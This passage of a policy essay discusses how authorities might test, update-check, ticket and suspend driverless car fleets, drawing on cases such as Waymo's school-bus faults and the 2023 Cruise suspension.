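| UN Regulation 185 | National type-approval authority | Road trials form part of the evidence, with few fixed pass marks |
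| Great Britain | Transport secretary | The Act does not require one |
| California | DMV, plus the utilities commission for paid rides | No |

In the Netherlands, the CBR's driving examiners advise the RDW on a vehicle's driving behaviour, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Beleidskompas wijziging wet- en regelgeving testen voor andere doeleinden*. Examiners therefore give an opinion on an application there even if the vehicle doesn't take a driving test.

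### Should a failed test bar a car from driving alone?

Sivak and Schoettle argued in 2015 that self-driving vehicles should have to pass a licensing test. The University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* lists among their reasons that the cars of the time had trouble in bad weather and had been tested little in snow. Some of today's systems have largely overcome these weaknesses, but a new developer's system may not have.

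Their objection to graduated licences, that a car does not improve with practice, has held up better. It is also a reason to treat a car more strictly than a learner, since an examiner can forgive a learner's clumsy merge partly because the learner will improve.

They also worried about dilemmas, such as a car that must hit either a cyclist or a pushchair. Schmitz (2015) reports in *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?* that they wanted the car's choices to match society's norms. No examiner could stage such a dilemma. The EU regulation instead deals with part of the problem by forbidding a system to weigh lives by personal characteristics or to rank the people outside the car below its passengers.

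Henry Liu's 2024 call for a national test had more to do with when the government acts. He told Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, that the US government investigates only after serious incidents, so the public depends on companies regulating themselves. He wanted a car to show that it could turn left across traffic without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign, and detect and yield to a small pedestrian. He was open to a voluntary version. His own group's scenarios contain no stop signs, so they would not check all of this.

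Others would rather rely on safety cases, because half an hour of driving covers so little. Koopman's argument about maturity is a good reason to distrust a pass, but a much weaker reason to excuse a fail. If a safety case claims that the car obeys traffic signs and the car then drives past a no-entry sign, the claim is false, or at least needs more evidence. A test drive is a useful check on such claims because someone other than the company chooses the route.

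Others prefer crash records, which could replace a test for Waymo but not for a company with twenty cars.

Developers fear that a strict rule would keep safer cars off the road. Tesla's Elon Musk has long complained that federal regulation holds back innovation. In Europe, Hervé de Tréglodé, an expert on autonomous vehicles, blames slow progress partly on rules such as the requirement for a safety driver. He told China Daily (*Europe gives green light to driverless cars*, 2026) that American and Chinese companies start in one neighbourhood, remove the safety driver and then launch commercially, whereas European trials run for six months and stop.

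Delaying permission for a system that is safer than human drivers allows crashes that it would have prevented. Suppose human drivers have three reported crashes per million miles, as in Michigan, and a robotaxi fleet has 68 per cent fewer, as Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo. The fleet then prevents about two crashes for every million miles it drives in place of humans. If it would have replaced a million miles of human driving a week, a six-month delay leads to about 53 more crashes, most of them minor.

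But a driving test would rarely cause such a delay for a good system. A car that makes a fault serious enough to fail a test once every 5,000 km would pass all ten 25 km tests about 95 per cent of the time. If it did fail, its engineers could study the recording, fix the fault and submit the car again. A system that keeps failing must be making such faults every few dozen kilometres. The developers' objection is therefore strongest for a system that often breaks the rules but still crashes less than people do.

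Such systems exist, and Waymo's behaviour around school buses in Austin is the best test of the argument. Taking every Waymo car off the road in every city would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented. Letting the cars carry on as before was also hard to justify, since a child who steps out from behind a bus is relying on traffic to stop. The school district asked Waymo not to operate while pupils were travelling until it had fixed the fault, but Waymo declined. The district's request seems the better answer, because it would have removed most of the danger and left the rest of the service running. Waymo also could not point to a better record in Austin, where early figures showed no advantage over human drivers.

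Crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry is different because the rule does not suit the situation. The remedy is to write an exception or, as in Germany, to let a technical supervisor approve the manoeuvre. Parking violations by robotaxis matter even less. They justify fines, which give the company a reason to find better places to stop.

Speeding is a harder case because merging at the legal limit into faster traffic can be dangerous, so a company could plausibly claim that its vehicles' speeding prevents crashes. But this claim suits the company, and it does not apply to a 30 km/h zone outside a school. An authority could ask for evidence by type of road and allow an exception only where the evidence supports it. Ideally, it would also make the exception public, because other drivers might reasonably ask why they may not do the same.

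On balance, the authority should not let a company without a driving record run cars unsupervised after a failed test until the company has fixed the fault and passed again. The authority has little other evidence to judge the company by, and supervised cars can keep collecting data in the meantime. If a fleet with a long, good record fails, the authority should restrict it in the places, hours or conditions in which the fault occurs and set a deadline for fixing it. Banning the whole fleet makes sense when the fault could recur almost anywhere, as with running red lights. These restrictions should not apply to marks lost on actions that require a human body, such as the shoulder check.

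### Examining updates

Software updates can make a permission out of date. The EU regulation requires a software identification number that covers the parts relevant to the approval, and the car's record of each event must show which software was running. The company also needs an update process certified under a separate UN regulation. If an update affects what the authority approved, the company must apply for an extension, which may require new tests. Otherwise it can release the update. The company makes the first judgement about whether an update affects the approval, which is hard to do when a neural network has been retrained.

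Repeating the whole driving test after every update would catch very little. Suppose a fleet makes one fault serious enough to fail the test every 5,000 km, and an update doubles that to one every 2,500 km. The chance of passing a 25 km test falls only from 99.5 to 99.0 per cent. A gradual release works much better. If the fleet drives a million km a day and one car in a hundred gets the update first, those cars cover 70,000 km in a week. Over that distance the old software would make about 14 such faults and the new software about 28, a noticeable difference. However, the extra 14 faults would happen among people who did not agree to the experiment. The method also requires somebody to count faults as well as crashes.

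A short examination is more useful for checking a repair, such as Waymo's unsuccessful first fixes to how its cars behave around school buses. An authority could have parked a bus with its lights flashing on a closed road and sent the updated car past it a few dozen times from several angles. It could then repeat the test for every later update to catch the fault if it returned.

### Tickets without a driver

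A speeding ticket normally goes to the driver. For driverless cars in California, police have instead sent the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance since July 2026. The notice carries no fixed fine, but it reaches the DMV, which issues the permits. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator and can receive an ordinary ticket. The British Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. If the car does something that would be an offence by a human driver, the authorities can order changes, fine the company or suspend the authorisation. A person in the driver's seat is not liable for the driving while the system is in charge.

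Germany's penalty point system does not suit a fleet of automated cars. A driver who reaches eight points loses the licence, and points for lesser offences expire after two and a half years. A fleet of thousands of identical cars could reach eight points in a day. Adjusting the limit for distance would instead make it absurdly lenient. A person who drives 12,000 km a year covers 30,000 km in two and a half years, so eight points over that time means one point per 3,750 km. At the same rate, a fleet that drives a million km a day would lose its licence only at about 267 points a day.

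Both results are useless because police catch only a tiny share of human offences, whereas a robotaxi records nearly everything it does. It makes more sense to look at whether a company repeats an offence after it has had time to fix the problem. Penalty points for human drivers serve a similar purpose, since a driver gets a reprimand, then a warning, and loses the licence only after continuing to offend.

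### Suspending a fleet

The best-known suspension followed a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over to the kerb. About three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped operating driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

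A driving test would not have revealed this fault, because examiners do not simulate a pedestrian trapped under the car. Pulling over after a collision is also usually right. Under the EU regulation, a car that has been in an accident should stop and then aim for a safe resting place. A system could follow that wording and still need to check whether someone is trapped underneath.

The case also shows that suspending an automated system affects far more vehicles than withdrawing a dangerous driver's licence. Every Cruise car ran much the same software, so a suspension had to cover all of them, and passengers lost the whole service at once. This makes regulators reluctant to act and gives companies a strong reason to play down a fault. Smaller sanctions would help. In Germany, for example, a state authority can withdraw its approval for one operating area while the KBA's permit for the vehicle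 stays valid elsewhere.

Companies sometimes restrict themselves in this way. In November 2026 Waymo stopped running robotaxis on American motorways, according to a headline that accompanies Autohaus' *Autonomes Fahren in Europa*. An authority could impose the same limit on any fleet that drives badly on motorways, and lift it after the updated cars have driven there with an examiner on board.
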